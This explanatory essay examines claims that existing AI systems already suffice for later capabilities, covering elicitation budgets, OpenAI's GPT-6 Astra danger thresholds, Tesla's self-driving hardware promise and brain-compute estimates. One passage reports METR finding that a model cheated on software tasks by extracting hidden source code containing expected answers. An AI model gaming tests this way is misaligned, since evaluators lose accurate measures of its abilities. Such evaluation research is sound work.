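# Claims that existing AI systems already contain what later capabilities need

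## What it means to say that a system is already sufficient

A sufficiency claim is a claim that an existing AI system can reach a stated ability through permitted changes, without replacing the part that is supposed to be sufficient. An inability claim is a claim that no permitted change within a stated budget would give the system that ability. Companies, researchers and critics make both kinds of claim, usually without most of the details needed to check them.

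In October 2016 the carmaker Tesla announced that all the cars it was producing would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", in a post that the news site Electrek reprinted. The software was to come later. In September 2026 OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra with a safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes four tests of skill in biological design. Astra fell short of the company's provisional threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. Tesla's expectation that cars already on sale would be sufficient and OpenAI's judgment that its finished model was not both depend partly on what the system would do after further work, so observing what it does today cannot settle either question.

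### The parts and the changes

These claims may be about hardware, an architecture or weights. Hardware is the physical equipment, such as chips, memory and a car's cameras and other sensors. An architecture is the design of a neural network, which sets what calculations the network performs and how they connect. Most of today's language models use an architecture called the transformer. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, which determine how it behaves.

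The claim that a system's weights are sufficient is the most demanding. If a particular set of weights is enough for some ability, then the architecture and the hardware that runs it are enough too, because those weights already work on them. The reverse does not follow, since a computer may be fast enough for a task that no existing model can do. But if no software could make a machine do the task, then no weights running on that machine could do it either.

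A base model is a language model that has finished its main training on large amounts of text. Developers then usually apply post-training, which is further training, by examples or by reward, to make the model more useful or more capable. This is often called fine-tuning, especially when done on a small scale. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps without changing its weights. Developers can also use more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it, for instance by letting the model reason for longer. Elicitation is bringing out the best performance a model can reach on a task, by prompting, scaffolding or training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance measured in a test and what the model could do with better elicitation.

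### The definition

With these parts and changes in hand, the claim has an exact form. System S is sufficient for ability C at reliability r in conditions D within budget B if some change m, costing at most B, makes S succeed at C with probability at least r in D. Writing m(S) for the changed system:

there is an m with cost(m) ≤ B such that P(m(S) succeeds at C, in D) ≥ r.

B is the modification budget: the money, computing power, data, skill and time that someone may use to change the system before judging it. The order of the terms means that a single change has to work across all of D. Finding a different change for each task would prove something weaker. In its elicitation guidelines, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sets apart failures that are easy to correct on any particular task but may have no fix that works well on every task. One of its examples is an agent that checks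 each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry helps on that task but may hurt on others.

Everyday claims tend to fill in one or two of the five blanks. Leaving any of them empty lets the meaning move.

If a claim leaves S unspecified, people can keep defending it after parts of the system have been replaced. If a manufacturer fits a faster computer and the car then drives itself, the old computer was not sufficient, even if one still calls it the same car. It is harder to decide whether two AI models count as the same system. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the category in which it tracks whether models can advance AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's determination in November that GPT-6.2 Astra did reach it. The implications for GPT-6 Astra depend on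 how OpenAI trained the later model. If the later model is the earlier one's weights plus more training, then GPT-6 Astra was already sufficient for anyone able to pay for that training, though the September statement may well have been right about the model as released. If OpenAI trained the later model from scratch, its result is little evidence about the earlier weights.

C needs a rule for what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on software tasks, the measured ability depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Refusals raise the same problem. On a test of the practical laboratory knowledge that matters for biological threats, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. OpenAI reasoned that a refusal can hide an ability, so it then counted refusals, and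 answers in which the model held back for safety reasons, as successes. This raised the score for the same answers to 90%.

For r, it helps to think of tasks that a model solves only some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on what training by reward does to reasoning, defines capability by the model's chance of solving a task within a computing budget. It sets one threshold for practical impossibility and another for reliable solving, and success between them is erratic. Many disputes over whether a model "can" do something are about tasks in that middle range. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50. That may be enough for somebody looking for a flaw in a program,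 who can check every attempt automatically, but not for a passenger whose safety depends on every attempt succeeding.

The conditions D can greatly change how much a claim promises. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the 2016 hardware fully capable of "Level 5 autonomy", as The Drive reported. Level 5 is the top of the industry's scale and means driving wherever and whenever a human driver could. A claim limited to dry motorways in daylight would have promised far less. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that test conditions can mislead in both directions. Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability because they leave out much of the mess of real work. They can also understate it when a CAPTCHA or a server failure ends an attempt that could have continued with human help.

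People most often leave out B, the budget for changes to the system, and that omission does the most damage. Two people can disagree about whether a model can do something and both be right, if one means the model as shipped and the other means the model after a month of fine-tuning. The right budget depends on who might make the changes. METR's guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which is a budget expressed in words, partly because somebody may steal the model, publish it, or modify it from inside the company. Setting a budget is harder still for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and modify. Nobody can undo its release, so the budget has to cover whatever its users will try in later years, including methods nobody has invented yet.

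### Why a success proves more than a failure

The inability claim is the exact denial of the sufficiency claim. To deny that some change works is to assert that every affordable change fails:

for every m with cost(m) ≤ B, P(m(S) succeeds at C, in D) < r.

Claims of sufficiency and claims of inability therefore need different evidence. One working change proves sufficiency and refutes inability, however many earlier attempts failed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task conclusively establishes that a system has the ability, so tests set a lower limit on what it can do.

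A demonstration still has to match what fills the blanks. A single success shows only that the probability of success is above zero, while the claim requires it to be at least r. To conclude with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 299 successes in a row. A 99% success rate per trip would still be far too low for a self-driving car, though one success may be enough proof for a cyberattack that only has to work once. Barnett and Thiergart add that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another, so a demonstration counts for the conditions in which it took place.

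A failed attempt rules out much less, and may not even be informative about the change under test. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that a model may miss a single item because its output was unstable, the wording was ambiguous, or the marking software misread the answer. Repeating the prompt deals with chance failures, but a hundred repetitions still test only one m, and the inability claim covers every m within the budget. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a statement that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking".

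OpenAI's Astra system card describes its results as a lower bound and lists more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolding among the things that could bring out more capability. In one of the four biological tests, Astra had to predict whether altered virus shells would package properly, and it scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. The score alone doesn't establish whether better elicitation would close that gap, and the claim that Astra lacks the ability depends on the answer. Developers may therefore want a safety margin between the measured ability and the level they consider dangerous, to allow for error and later gains. This matters in practice because some safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions) rest on a model lacking an ability.

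A developer may be unable, for a time, to say whether a system already has a capability. On August 7, 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model can meet that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and building working attacks on them, all without human help. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but it no longer had grounds to say that Astra could not. It tightened security at once. By the time of the September 3 system card, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

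Testers can sometimes establish that a system lacks an ability by reasoning from how it works, without trying everything. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives a deliberately trivial example: the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, show that it cannot process audio. Such an argument covers a whole class of changes at once, since no prompt will enable GPT-2 to process audio, and in that respect it is much stronger than many failed tests. However, it holds only for the changes it covers. If GPT-2 is combined with a speech-to-text program, which is scaffolding that takes little work to add, the combined system can respond to a spoken question.

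### What a blank hard drive contains

An empty one-terabyte hard drive can store any program of that size or smaller. If one such program would drive a car perfectly, writing the right eight trillion bits would put it on the drive. The writing takes a few hours. The whole difficulty is working out which bits to write, and a definition that allows an unlimited budget ignores that difficulty. Under that definition, the drive "contains" the perfect driving program, along with every other program that fits, and so does any other drive of the same size.

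A sufficiency claim without a budget is therefore a claim about capacity. It has some content, because hardware can fall short. A drive can be too small, and software cannot fix a camera that is unable to see in the dark. But the claim leaves out nearly everything a buyer or regulator would want to know, namely whether anyone can find the missing program, when, and at what price.

Most people would say that a trained model contains its abilities in some fuller sense than the drive does. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give that intuition a measure. Take a task T and a target score δ. Let L(T, δ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score unaided, and L(T, δ | θ) the length of the shortest program that reaches it when it may also use a model's weights θ. The information that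 the weights contain about the task is the saving:

I = L(T, δ) − L(T, δ | θ).

The saving is almost nothing for the blank drive, because a string of zeros does not help anyone write a driving program, but it can be very large for trained models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models of 3 to 32 billion weights on school mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found that additions as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks.

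They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits gets it to a score of δ. This is very close to a sufficiency claim, with b as the budget and δ as the standard of success. They see no principled way to choose a size of b below which an ability was "really" there already, so they plot the whole trade-off between length and score instead. Proof and refutation are asymmetric here too. No procedure can compute the shortest length in general. Any working program gives an upper bound on it, but a failed search for a shorter program does not show that none exists.

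Program length is an incomplete modification budget, though, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits of the finished program but not the work of finding it. Suppose that a drive holds the perfect driving program in encrypted form, and that the key is 32 bytes long. Measured by length alone, gaining the ability takes only 32 bytes, but someone without the key has no practical way to use the program. A budget meant to guide decisions has to include the search, which is why the definition counts money, computing power, data, skill and time.

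### Necessary parts, potential ability and overhang

A condition is sufficient if it guarantees a result, and necessary if the result cannot happen without it. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google defines its danger thresholds as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm, which makes them necessary conditions. A model that reaches a threshold may still cause no harm, because an attack also requires materials, opportunity and intent. A model that falls short should be unable to cause that harm, provided Google has thought of every way it could happen.

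Inability arguments rely on necessity because it is easier to show that one indispensable step is missing than to test a whole catastrophe. OpenAI's biological tests follow this pattern. The company identified creative ideas and the design of new pathogens as likely bottlenecks and tested stand-ins for the design work. The argument fails if a person or another tool can supply the missing step. Sufficiency is harder to show because it requires a complete list of what is needed. A car may need cameras, a fast computer and working brakes to drive itself, but having all three does not show that it needs nothing else.

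Present ability is the case in which the budget is zero: the system can already do the task. Everything beyond that is potential to some degree, and writers differ on where to draw the line between having an ability and lacking it. On a philosophical account reported in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so it can have the ability without showing it on a given occasion. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training. In the terms used here, its budget allows prompts and steering but no training. That line is reasonable, but an "absent" ability may need only a small training run, so anyone judging the risk of an open-weight model would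 have to count it.

The word "overhang" can cause similar confusion. Some people use it to mean spare computing power. On this view, existing chips could run far more capable software than anyone has written, so a better algorithm would take effect at once. This is a sufficiency claim about hardware, and people who make it usually don't estimate how much work finding the algorithm would take. "Capability overhang" instead means ability that existing systems could deliver but that nobody has yet elicited or put to use. If the ability has not been elicited, better prompts, scaffolding or post-training would reveal it. If it is well known but unused, for example because firms have not reorganised their work around it, the system needs almost no modification, and the remaining work is adoption. A model can have a great deal of unused ability and almost no elicitation gap, so evidence that people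 make little use of a model does not show that testers have underestimated it.

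## Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware to drive themselves

In October 2016, Tesla promised that its cars had the hardware to drive themselves. This is probably the best-documented claim that existing AI hardware was sufficient for a later capability. Tesla used the promise to sell cars for years, replaced the computer once to keep it, and withdrew it for about 4 million cars in April 2026. The company has since given technical reasons for the failure, some of which can be roughly checked against published figures.

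### The announcement and the first new computers

In its 2016 post *All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware*, Tesla promised self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". The hardware included eight cameras covering all directions, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a forward-facing radar. WikiChip's table of Tesla's hardware generations, *Tesla FSD*, lists the computer as Nvidia's Drive PX 2.

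Ferris (2016) reported in *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware* that Musk told reporters it would take some time to validate the software and win regulators' approval, but that "the foundation is laid". People who bought a car in 2016 were relying on Tesla's forecast about software it had not yet written. Tesla had spent a year testing the equipment and aimed to show a car driving itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it missed that date. At first the new cars couldn't even do everything that driver assistance normally covers, because Tesla limited automatic emergency braking and lane holding while it calibrated the equipment, The Drive reported.

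Tesla released a revised computer, Hardware 2.5, in August 2017, and Hardware 3, built around a chip of its own design, in spring 2019. It had formed the design team for that chip in February 2016, eight months before the October 2016 announcement, according to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*. Tesla said it saw no alternative that fitted the problem. This casts some doubt on the October claim, because the cars then on sale used Nvidia's chips. Tesla may still have believed the claim, since a company may want a cheaper or more efficient chip even when its present one can do the job.

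In March 2019 Musk said that anyone who had bought Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's optional software package, would get the new computer free. The sensors and wiring could stay as they were. The news site Teslarati also quotes him as saying that the cars had "all the hardware necessary, compute and otherwise". The 2016 claim had included the computer, so replacing it narrowed the claim to the sensors and wiring.

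Tesla's earlier promise also restricted the design of Hardware 3. Tesla wanted the computer to fit cars it had already sold, so it had to go behind the glove box and draw less than 100 watts. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, lists this among the goals Tesla presented at an engineering conference, along with more than 50 trillion neural-network operations per second from each chip. The finished chip could perform 73.7 trillion, and Tesla reported that the computer processed 21 times as many camera frames per second as Hardware 2.5. But Tesla had no working driverless system on which to base its targets, so meeting them did not show that the computer was enough to drive a car.

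### How Tesla withdrew the claim

Hardware 4, which Tesla now calls AI4, reached customers in early 2023. In *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, an analysis of the company's chips, Patel and Kostovic (2023) wrote that Tesla still wanted Hardware 3 to achieve full self-driving. They thought this was probably because it didn't want to retrofit the cars of everyone who had paid for FSD.

In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to upgrade the hardware 3 computers in cars whose owners had bought its Full Self-Driving package. Quartz reports that he called the job "painful and difficult". According to The Driven, an Australian news site, the upgrade was to be free, and Musk was relieved that more people had not bought the package. Nine months later Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that the company had "not completely given up on hardware 3". Electrek (2025) interpreted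 this as a partial retreat from Musk's admission and noted that Tesla had still not given owners a concrete plan.

On April 22, 2026, Musk told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", meaning driving with nobody watching the road. In 2025 he had conceded only that Tesla would need to replace the computers, but now he was saying that no software could make them sufficient. He said this was because Hardware 3 had one eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth.

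Tesla offered FSD buyers a discounted trade-in or a retrofit with a new computer and new cameras. Musk suggested building small factories in large cities to do the work, because service centres would be too slow. By July he had no firm date and was talking about fitting a later chip that was not yet in production, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). At the shareholders' meeting on December 3, he said owners would get a discount or be able to transfer their FSD package. Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, concludes that Tesla has in practice dropped the retrofit.

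At the same meeting, Musk gave a new explanation for Hardware 3's bandwidth shortfall, according to *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said AI4 was designed to have three times the bandwidth of Hardware 3 but actually had about eight times as much. He blamed a component designed by another company, in the controller for the network that carries data around the chip, and said it looked like a hardware defect. He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the fault. According to IT之家, Tesla had previously blamed the shortfall on self-driving needing more computing power than expected.

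### Why memory bandwidth limits a driving network

A car's computer stores most of a network's weights in memory chips next to the processor. Each time the network runs, the processor has to fetch the weights and combine them with data from the cameras. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the memory and the processor, usually given in gigabytes per second (GB/s). If the weights arrive too slowly, the processor's arithmetic units sit idle, and adding more units does not make the network run faster.

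Memory bandwidth matters more for some kinds of neural network than for others. Tesla designed the Hardware 3 chip mainly for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at thousands of positions in an image, so the processor can fetch a weight once and use it many times. An autoregressive transformer produces its output one piece at a time, each depending on the ones before, and has to read its weights again for every piece. Musk said in April that in such a network "memory bandwidth is the chokepoint", in remarks reproduced in the forum thread *Tesla autonomy struggles, little in sight in 2026*.

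The published peak bandwidth of a Hardware 3 chip is 68 GB/s. Patel and Kostovic give 224 GB/s for an AI4 chip. On those figures, Hardware 3 has 30% of AI4's bandwidth, close to the one third that Musk said Tesla had intended. But one eighth of AI4's bandwidth would be 28 GB/s, about 40% of Hardware 3's published peak.

If the computer has to read every weight in a driving network 30 times a second, roughly once per video frame, the largest network it can use is the bandwidth divided by 30.

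| Chip | Bandwidth | Largest network read 30 times a second |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3, published figure | 68 GB/s | 2.3 GB |
| Hardware 3, at one eighth of AI4 | 28 GB/s | 0.9 GB |
| AI4, published figure | 224 GB/s | 7.5 GB |

The Hardware 3 chip works with 8-bit numbers, so a gigabyte holds about a billion weights. The fault would therefore have cut the largest usable network from about 2.3 billion weights to 0.9 billion. The chip's memory can hold up to 8 GB, so a larger network would fit, but the processor couldn't read it fast enough.

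This calculation ignores on-chip memory, which holds data beside the arithmetic units so the processor doesn't have to fetch it again. Each Hardware 3 chip has two 32 MiB blocks, or about 67 megabytes. That can hold a large share of a small convolutional network but only 7% of a 0.9 GB network. Other simplifications make the estimate too generous. Camera data and intermediate results also use bandwidth, and an autoregressive network that needs ten passes per frame could be only a tenth as large. Splitting one network between the computer's two chips would give up a safeguard, because Tesla designed them to plan separately and compare their answers.

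The figure of 28 GB/s is also uncertain. It is one eighth of 224 GB/s, AI4's theoretical peak, but Musk compared effective bandwidth, which is what a chip achieves in use. If AI4 achieves 80% of its peak, one eighth of that is 22 GB/s. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) instead puts AI4 at about 384 GB/s, which would leave Hardware 3 with 48 GB/s. The 224 GB/s figure fits the evidence better, because Patel and Kostovic derive it from the speed and width of the memory connection, and because 68 GB/s would be less than a fifth of 384 GB/s, well short of the intended third.

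### Three reasons the hardware fell short

In 2016 Tesla chose its cars' cameras and computer before it had software that could drive without supervision, so it had to guess how much computing power driving would need. That is enough to explain why the 2016 computer failed, and the fault in Hardware 3 played no part in that failure. Musk's comment about the capability missing from Hardware 3 fits this explanation: "We did think at one point it would have that." In 2023, Patel and Kostovic described Tesla as stubbornly convinced that a car needed little computing power. Tesla also had to keep costs down because it sold cars in large numbers. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and its rival Cruise used far more expensive chips during development. Tesla's belief may have been sincere, but it was also convenient because the company was selling cars with modest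 computers.

The requirement then rose as Tesla's networks grew. In April 2026 Musk said that version 15 of FSD would use a "large model", which according to Teslarati has ten times as many parameters (weights). Tesla's choice of larger networks does not prove that every network small enough for the old hardware would fail. Tesla has good grounds for saying that its current approach will not fit on Hardware 3, but Musk's claim that Hardware 3 cannot support self-driving goes further. This difference matters little to owners, since nobody but Tesla is going to write the missing software.

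In June 2026 Tesla began sending Hardware 3 cars a smaller version of FSD called v14 Lite. Tesla had described it as "distilled", which means that a small network is trained to imitate a larger one. The release shows that better software could still improve what the old computer could do, seven years after its launch. But v14 Lite requires a driver to supervise it, so it does not provide the self-driving ability that Tesla had sold.

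The fault Musk described in December is a different kind of failure, because the part did not meet its specification. Tesla could have found this out without knowing anything about what driving requires. Engineers can measure a chip's bandwidth by running a program that moves data as fast as it can, and Tesla had working chips in December 2017, over a year before it put them in customers' cars. Its engineers may well have known for years, or the slowdown may have appeared only under the access patterns of newer networks; Musk's remarks don't make clear which. In 2023, two outsiders, Patel and Kostovic, noticed that AI4's bandwidth had risen about 3.3 times over Hardware 3's, while its computing power had risen only about 1.7 times. They inferred that Hardware 3 had struggled to keep its processors busy.

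The fault should not be blamed for the whole failure. A Hardware 3 chip that met its specification would still have had less than a third of AI4's bandwidth, and Tesla has not shown that this would have been enough. The retrofit Tesla offered in April also included new cameras. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported that neither the computers nor the cameras in these cars were adequate for unsupervised driving. Hardware 3's main cameras have 1.2 megapixels, compared with 5 for AI4's. However, the old cameras may need replacing partly because of compatibility with the new computer, so the replacement alone does not prove that their images are too poor for self-driving.

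### The lawsuits

Tesla owners have brought class actions in the United States, China and Australia. In a California case, *LoSavio v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs say that Tesla falsely advertised cars sold since October 2016 as having the hardware needed for full self-driving. A federal judge had allowed three classes of California buyers to sue together, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision on October 16, 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Tesla Just Won in Court*).

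The claim appeared on Tesla's page about Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, but customers could buy a car without visiting that page. The appeals court therefore held that what each buyer had seen was too individual a question for a class action. It did not decide whether the hardware claim was true. The case continues, and buyers can still sue individually, though few would find it worthwhile when legal costs exceed the price of the software. Tesla denies the buyers' allegations.

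### Whether AI4 is enough

Tesla now makes the same claim for AI4. When an owner asked in November 2026 whether to wait for the next chip, AI5, Musk answered that AI5 would go into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that cars would keep using AI4. "That's enough to solve superhuman driving", he wrote, according to Faisal (2026) in *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*.

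Tesla has better evidence this time, of a kind it lacked for the Nvidia computer in 2016. In June 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin, using Model Y cars that Musk described as unmodified. New Model Ys had carried AI4 for about two years by then, so the service started on AI4. For the first seven months, a Tesla employee rode in each car to monitor it. Tesla began offering some rides without an employee in January 2026, and by April it had expanded the service to Dallas and Houston. According to MarketBeat, Musk said that the service had caused no accidental injuries and that validation was the main thing slowing it down.

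The crash reports are less encouraging. By mid-January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin to the federal road-safety regulator. Extrapolating from Tesla's published mileage gives about 800,000 miles by then, or one crash every 57,000 miles, with employees still on board. The rate is hard to compare with ordinary accident statistics, because companies must report minor collisions that human drivers often don't. Unlike other companies in the database, Tesla withholds its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell how many were its cars' fault. The distance is also too short to judge much about the risk of deaths, since there is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, a hundred times what the Austin cars had covered.

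Remote assistance makes it harder to judge from Tesla's taxi service whether its cars can drive themselves. In a job advertisement in late 2024, Tesla said that it needed to be able to access and control its cars and robots remotely. If staff help cars out of difficult situations, a count of completed trips overstates what the computer can do alone, unless Tesla also publishes how often staff step in and in what situations.

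No one has yet shown that AI4 is sufficient for customers' cars to drive themselves. The robotaxis operate with company support in areas that Tesla has chosen and checked, whereas a customer may drive anywhere. Musk accepts that this is a harder problem. Asked in April when customers would get unsupervised driving, he said he was "just guessing" but thought it would probably be in the fourth quarter. It would come gradually, as Tesla confirmed that each area was safe. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) reports that he mentioned complex intersections, bad road markings and weather as obstacles. He also said large-scale use should wait for major improvements to the software's design, which he expected in version 15.

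刘 (2026) reports in *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消* that Tesla began releasing version 15 in North America on November 21. Tesla credits it with a 25-fold improvement in handling safety-critical situations, which would greatly strengthen the case for AI4 if it holds up. But the larger networks also use up AI4's bandwidth advantage over Hardware 3. In the simple calculation above, a network ten times the size of one that just fits Hardware 3 would need 9.3 GB, more than the 7.5 GB AI4 can read in time. Tesla can get around this limit by starting from a smaller network, using only some of the weights on each frame, or storing each weight in fewer bits. Even so, bandwidth could become the constraint on AI4, as it did on Hardware 3.

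Tesla's plans for an improved chip have added to the doubts. In April Musk announced an upgrade, first called AI4 Plus and later AI4.5, with twice the memory and about 10% more computing power and bandwidth. Electrek asked why Tesla would need it if AI4 was already enough. Musk's explanation was that AI4 would get old and that the upgrade would use newer memory. That is a reasonable answer, since manufacturers often revise parts that work. (Electrek also used the name AI4.5 for another revision, which it said Tesla had quietly begun fitting to some Model Ys in January.)

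In December The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk had abandoned the upgrade. According to Faisal's summary of the report, the chip could not move data fast enough. Musk had already cut its planned memory from 32 to 24 GB, saying it was "hard to use 32GB anyway, given memory bandwidth constraints". The arithmetic supports this, since a chip with 10% more than AI4's published bandwidth would need about an eighth of a second to read 32 GB once, far too slow for a network that runs on every frame. The cancellation doesn't show whether AI4 is enough. Tesla may be dropping an upgrade it never needed, or it may have no replacement ready. The Information also reported that Tesla is considering versions of AI5 and AI6 for cars, which fits either explanation.

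### Waymo's objection to gradual improvement

Waymo has long argued that companies cannot reach full autonomy by steadily improving driver assistance. Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, said in a 2015 talk that expecting this was like expecting to fly one day by working hard at jumping. In January 2021, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, made the same argument about Tesla's approach, telling the German business magazine *Manager Magazin* that it was a misconception to expect a leap from driver assistance to full autonomy.

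When Google let employees try an early motorway assistant, they soon trusted it so much that they stopped watching the road. A system that is nearly good enough can therefore be more dangerous than a poor one, because the driver is no longer ready when it fails. Driver assistance can leave rare and difficult cases to the human, while a driverless car has to handle all of them, including failures of its own equipment. Supervised miles are therefore an imperfect test of whether a car can drive itself. Tesla's fleet was approaching 10 billion FSD miles in April 2026, but those miles reflect how the car and driver perform together, and when a driver takes over, nobody can be sure what the car would have done next.

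Tesla's robotaxis count against the strongest version of this argument. Their software grew out of the driver assistance that Tesla sells to customers, and it now carries some passengers with no employee in the car. Gradual improvement has evidently taken Tesla as far as a driverless service in selected areas, which one would not have expected from Krafcik's remark. Waymo's position is easier to defend if it means only that progress in driver assistance is a poor guide to when full autonomy will arrive or what hardware it will run on. Tesla's missed dates and replaced computers support that narrower claim.

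Tesla also settled on its hardware early, whereas Waymo left that decision until later. Patel and Kostovic wrote in 2023 that Waymo used full-sized graphics processors, which cost ten times as much as Tesla's chips, during development and early testing, and planned to design its own chips for later vehicles. This approach lets a company measure what its software needs before it chooses the hardware, but the cars are expensive and the fleet is small. Tesla could sell millions of cars and collect data from them, but it risked promising their owners too much.

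## Whether existing computers and the transformer design are enough for human-level AI

Many people have concluded from estimates of the human brain's computing power that existing computers are already fast enough for human-level AI and that only the software is missing. The brain, which runs on about 20 watts, gives them a working example to study. Tesla had no such example in 2016 when it had to guess how much computing power a driverless car would need, since nobody had built one that could drive everywhere. Some AI developers also think the basic design of the software is settled, because the transformer is good enough.

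### How much computing the brain does

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report measures computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication.

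His main method is to count the signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signal a second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The number of operations per signal is the most uncertain of these figures, because neuroscientists disagree about how much of the detail inside a neuron matters for thinking.

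Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the same limit applies to operations. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

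The Rubin chip that NVIDIA now has in full production performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

| Computing power | FLOP/s | Rubin chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹³ | 1/400 |
| More likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1/4 |
| Top of the main range | 10¹⁷ | 25 |
| Less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 250,000 |

One chip therefore exceeds Carlsmith's central figure, and a standard rack of 72 exceeds the top of his main range. Reaching 10²¹ FLOP/s would take only about six of the 100-megawatt data centres NVIDIA describes, with 40,000 chips each. The claim that existing computers can do arithmetic fast enough looks strong, even if Carlsmith's estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand.

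### What a count of operations leaves out

A computer also needs enough memory for the data it uses. At one byte per synapse, a copy of the brain's connections would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing the copy would take about 350 to 3,500 chips, even though a quarter of one chip could supposedly do the brain's computation. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. An efficient program might need much less memory than a copy of the brain, just as it might need fewer operations, but nobody knows how much less. Slow memory can also leave fast arithmetic units idle, as with Tesla's Hardware 3.

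A larger gap in the argument is the computation needed to find the program. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. For human-level AI, one guide to the computation needed is how much a person's brain does while growing up, which is about 10²⁴ operations over thirty years at Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 20 times as many to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and fell well short of people at many kinds of work. Unless Carlsmith's figure is much too low, training methods like GPT-4's get less out of each operation than a brain does.

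A newborn's brain also has a head start, because evolution has already shaped it. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, estimated in 2020 that repeating evolution's search on computers might take around 10⁴¹ operations. Finding the program could take almost anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations. Existing computers could perform 10²⁴ operations in weeks, but they could not perform 10⁴¹. The search also needs data, and some of what people learn from, such as years of acting in the world and seeing what happens, isn't stored in any archive.

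So the brain argument supports a claim about capacity, like the claim that a blank hard drive is big enough for a driving program. Carlsmith says that his estimates assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create", and do not imply that human-level AI will arrive soon.

### A 1994 computer that could have beaten Kasparov

In chess, people did eventually find the missing software. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how well a modern program would have played on the ordinary computers of that time.

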